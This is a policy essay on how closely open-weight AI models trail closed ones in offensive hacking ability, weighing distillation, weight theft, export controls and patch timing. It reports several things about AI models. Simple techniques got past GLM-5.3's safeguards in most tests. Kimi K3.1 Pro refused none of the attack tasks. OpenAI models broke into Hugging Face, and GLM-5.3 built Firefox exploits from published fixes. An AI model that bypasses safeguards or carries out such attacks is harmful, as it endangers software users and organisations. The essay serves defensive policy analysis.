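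Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts. Mythos Preview had been the first model of any kind to do so, in April, so the first open-weight success came three to four months later. K3 was still far behind the best closed models. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models. On ExploitBench, it never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, while the strongest models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also found K3 much more reliable than GLM-5.2 in long attacks, but recorded no verified solution on its harder set of challenges.

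GLM-5.3 followed in August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed publishing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its controls because it considered the model so capable at finding and exploiting flaws. Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the model completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multistage attack scenarios at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. Irregular had first seen a similar progression in GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that the research organisation Epoch AI placed GLM-5.3 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models, using an index that combines cyber tests.

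In the latest comparison, from 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) tested Moonshot's newest model on three new ranges with stronger security. The model's weights came out in November. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) gives the detailed results. On a small company network with antivirus software on every machine, K3.1 Pro completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2. K3.1 Pro also broke into a version of that network from outside in 1 of 10 attempts. Each successful run cost about $42, and the model refused none of the tasks. Neither model completed Zero Energy, the range that OpenAI's two Astra models solved.

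| Closed model | Open-weight model | Where they performed alike | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | GLM-5.2, June | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | GLM-5.2, June | Progress through "The Last Ones" | Just under 7 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Kimi K3, July | First full completion of "The Last Ones" | 3 to 4 months |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | GLM-5.3, August | First successes on Irregular's scenarios | About 8 months |
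| Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, October | AISI's new ranges | About 4.5 months |

Estimates of the delay range from three to eight months, and AISI's four to seven months is a reasonable working figure. It is close to the average for AI models in general, since Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed closed ones by about four months since January. The delay had narrowed by July but has stayed roughly the same since.

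All of these figures are approximate. The institutes count from a closed model's release, although its developer may have had it months earlier. AISI did not try to get the best possible performance out of the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. Irregular found that its tests of finding flaws planted in open-source code erred towards overestimating GLM-5.3, which had drawn on code it remembered from training in roughly 80% of the successful runs that reviewers examined. A model that remembers the original code can spot the change without much skill at finding flaws. Such memory matters less on a private range, where the model has to work through a network it has not seen.

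### Distillation and theft

A laboratory can shorten the delay by distilling a stronger model. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic is well placed to notice such a campaign because it can see its account records, but it also competes with the companies it accused.

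In July the US government made a similar accusation when Kratsios said that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3, according to Nusca (2026). China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation is common in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. Moonshot is unlikely to have built most of K3's ability by distilling Fable 5, because it had less than three weeks of ordinary access to the model before it released K3. Because of the June order, the public could use Fable 5 for only about three days in June and then from 1 July. Moonshot could still have added a short round of training on Fable's answers in that time.

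Distillation may also transfer hacking skill poorly. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this could explain K3's weak results on exploits. This is speculation, but it is plausible because Fable 5's safeguards block many answers about attacks, and a rival cannot train on answers it never receives. If this is right, a developer's safeguards slow the spread of the capability as well as its misuse.

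Stealing the weights would be quicker than distillation or independent research, because the thief gets the whole model at once. There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a foreign state stealing a frontier model's weights, though neither the thief nor the victim would have much reason to announce one. Weights have leaked, however. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online. That model was harmless by today's standards, but the leak showed that vetting recipients fails if even one of them passes the file on.

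A state that stole the weights of a strong hacking model would probably keep them secret. Its intelligence service would have the capability immediately, but criminals would still have to wait for an open-weight release.

### How many months could a weights control buy?

Suppose Model A is the first model to reach some level of hacking skill, and Model B, released *D* months later, is the first open-weight model to match it. Without a control, A's developer would sell the weights to a foreign buyer *s* months after A's release. With a control that works perfectly, the buyer has to wait for B. The control therefore delays the buyer by *D* − *s* months, or not at all if B is released before the sale would have taken place.

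| Time until B matches A | Sale on the day of release | Sale after two months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 7 months, as AISI measured | 4 to 7 months gained | 2 to 5 months gained |
| 2 to 3.5 months, if distillation halves the delay | 2 to 3.5 months gained | 0 to 1.5 months gained |

A weights control therefore delays the spread of a capability by about half a year at best. If the delay is 5.5 months, the middle of AISI's range, and the length of tasks models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, then by the time B appeared the best closed models could handle tasks about 2.2 times as long as at the start of the delay (2^(5.5/4.7)). With half that delay, the tasks would be only 1.5 times as long.

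Halving the delay is a pessimistic assumption, because AISI's measurements already include the effect of any past distillation. But if distillation has already halved the delay, open-weight models would trail by 8 to 14 months without it, and stopping it would gain as much time as a perfect weights control. A licence for weights would not stop distillation, which requires only access to the model, so the developer would have to catch the false accounts.

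The gain from controlling exports of weights is probably even smaller. Developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep their best weights private for commercial reasons and are not trying to sell them abroad, so most of the 4 to 7 months exists without any export rule. A licence requirement adds time only if a developer would otherwise have installed its model on a foreign customer's servers or stored the weights carelessly abroad.

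A government could gain more by delaying the release of B, but only if B's developer were within its jurisdiction. The leading open-weight models have been Chinese, and China's draft export list would give open-source releases an automatic licence. The United States has shown little interest in restricting open weights either. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that the administration supports open-weight models and ordinary distillation, but objects to covert copying. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the administration's voluntary review of frontier models does not cover open-source ones. Z.ai's two-week wait is the clearest example so far of anyone delaying an open-weight release because the model was good at hacking.

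### The encryption controls of the 1990s

Sceptics of export controls on software often point to encryption. In the early 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition. In 1991 an American programmer, Philip Zimmermann, released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case in 1996. Supporters also published PGP's source code as a printed book, which the rules did not cover, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the program.

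Companies had to obey the encryption export rules even though hobbyists could avoid them. American software firms sold foreigners weakened versions of their products, typically with 40-bit keys. Such a key has about a trillion possible values, and in 1995 a researcher in France took eight days to find one by trying values on idle computers. In January 2000 the Commerce Department relaxed most of its restrictions. It let companies export most retail encryption after a single review, and it stopped requiring licences for publicly available source code as long as the publisher notified the government.

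The weakened products were still causing trouble in 2015, when researchers discovered that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using the old export-grade keys, because programmers had never removed support for them. The flaw affected American browsers and websites too, although the control was meant to keep foreigners' communications readable.

Critics drew three lessons: copies of software cross borders even when the law forbids it, foreign suppliers provide whatever domestic firms can't export, and the controls mostly burden people who obey them. All three apply well to published model weights. Anyone can copy GLM-5.3 as easily as PGP, and Z.ai and Moonshot are the kind of foreign suppliers that American software firms warned about.

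The comparison with encryption is weaker for models that nobody has published. One good programmer could write strong encryption at home from published mathematics. Training a frontier model takes scarce hardware, so only a few organisations can do it, and governments know who most of them are. Officials in the 1990s had nothing comparable to control. But scarce hardware only limits how many developers can make such a model. If one of them publishes its weights, the scarcity no longer keeps others from using the model, because running it costs little.

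Unlike encryption, a hacking model also becomes less useful over time, as software makers repair the flaws it can find. Delaying its spread by six months could therefore make a real difference. The same delay achieved almost nothing for encryption, because good encryption from 1995 still protects a message today. A hacking model can harm people who have nothing to do with the sale, whereas encryption mainly protects the person who uses it. That gives governments a better reason to restrict hacking models than they had for encryption, provided the restriction works.

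### Time to patch, and who can use it

AISI calls the delay a "preparation time", in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before attackers get similar ones. Anthropic designed Project Glasswing around this idea. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write for Anthropic that Glasswing's partners used their head start to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. They judge that GLM-5.3 brought comparable abilities about five months later, and report that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. Anthropic has an interest in defending its restricted release. Finding a vulnerability also doesn't protect users until someone writes a fix and gets it onto their machines.

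That last step can help attackers. Mozilla publishes the code for its Firefox fixes before users receive the update. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could use this interval, with only the information available when each Firefox version came out. The model worked out the flaw from the published fix, built an exploit, and combined it with further steps when Firefox's other protections stopped it. The resulting web page could read files on a visitor's computer without the visitor clicking anything. The attack worked against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours.

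The experiment was harder than those figures suggest. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on preparation and testing, and the attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second, undisclosed flaw, which Mozilla has since fixed. Similar attempts on Chrome failed after the team had spent about as much again. Still, the results undermine the simplest version of the argument for delay. Once a capable open-weight model is available, attackers can use it to exploit each published repair before users install the update, and Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week partly to shorten that period. Flaws repaired before such a model appears carry less of this risk, so an early head start is more valuable than a later one.

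Whether foreign defenders lose from a restriction depends on what they are defending. When a Glasswing partner repairs a widely used browser, a clinic in Nairobi can benefit by installing the update, without access to Mythos. But the update won't fix the clinic's badly configured server or forgotten administrator account. To find those problems, the clinic needs someone to test its own network, preferably with a model as good as the attacker's.

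For that kind of work, a few months' wait can use up most of the advantage of early access. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, the EU's cybersecurity agency got it about three months later, and Moonshot published the weights of a comparable model in November. The agency therefore had a lead of roughly two months over anyone who could download those weights, and organisations that were never given access to Mythos 5 had no lead.

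Some defenders already rely on open-weight models. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face, which hosts such models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems able to stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities openly, replies in the same article that attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital cannot.

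Papadatos is probably right about the hospital, which is a good reason to want a delay, but not to keep the best models from the hospital's security contractors in the meantime. A restriction would keep most of the benefit of delay and avoid much of the harm if it gave trustworthy foreign defenders access as quickly as the June order's exemption restored it to some American ones. They would need access within weeks because, according to Faisal, AISI expects open-weight models to gain the abilities of today's best closed models during 2027.
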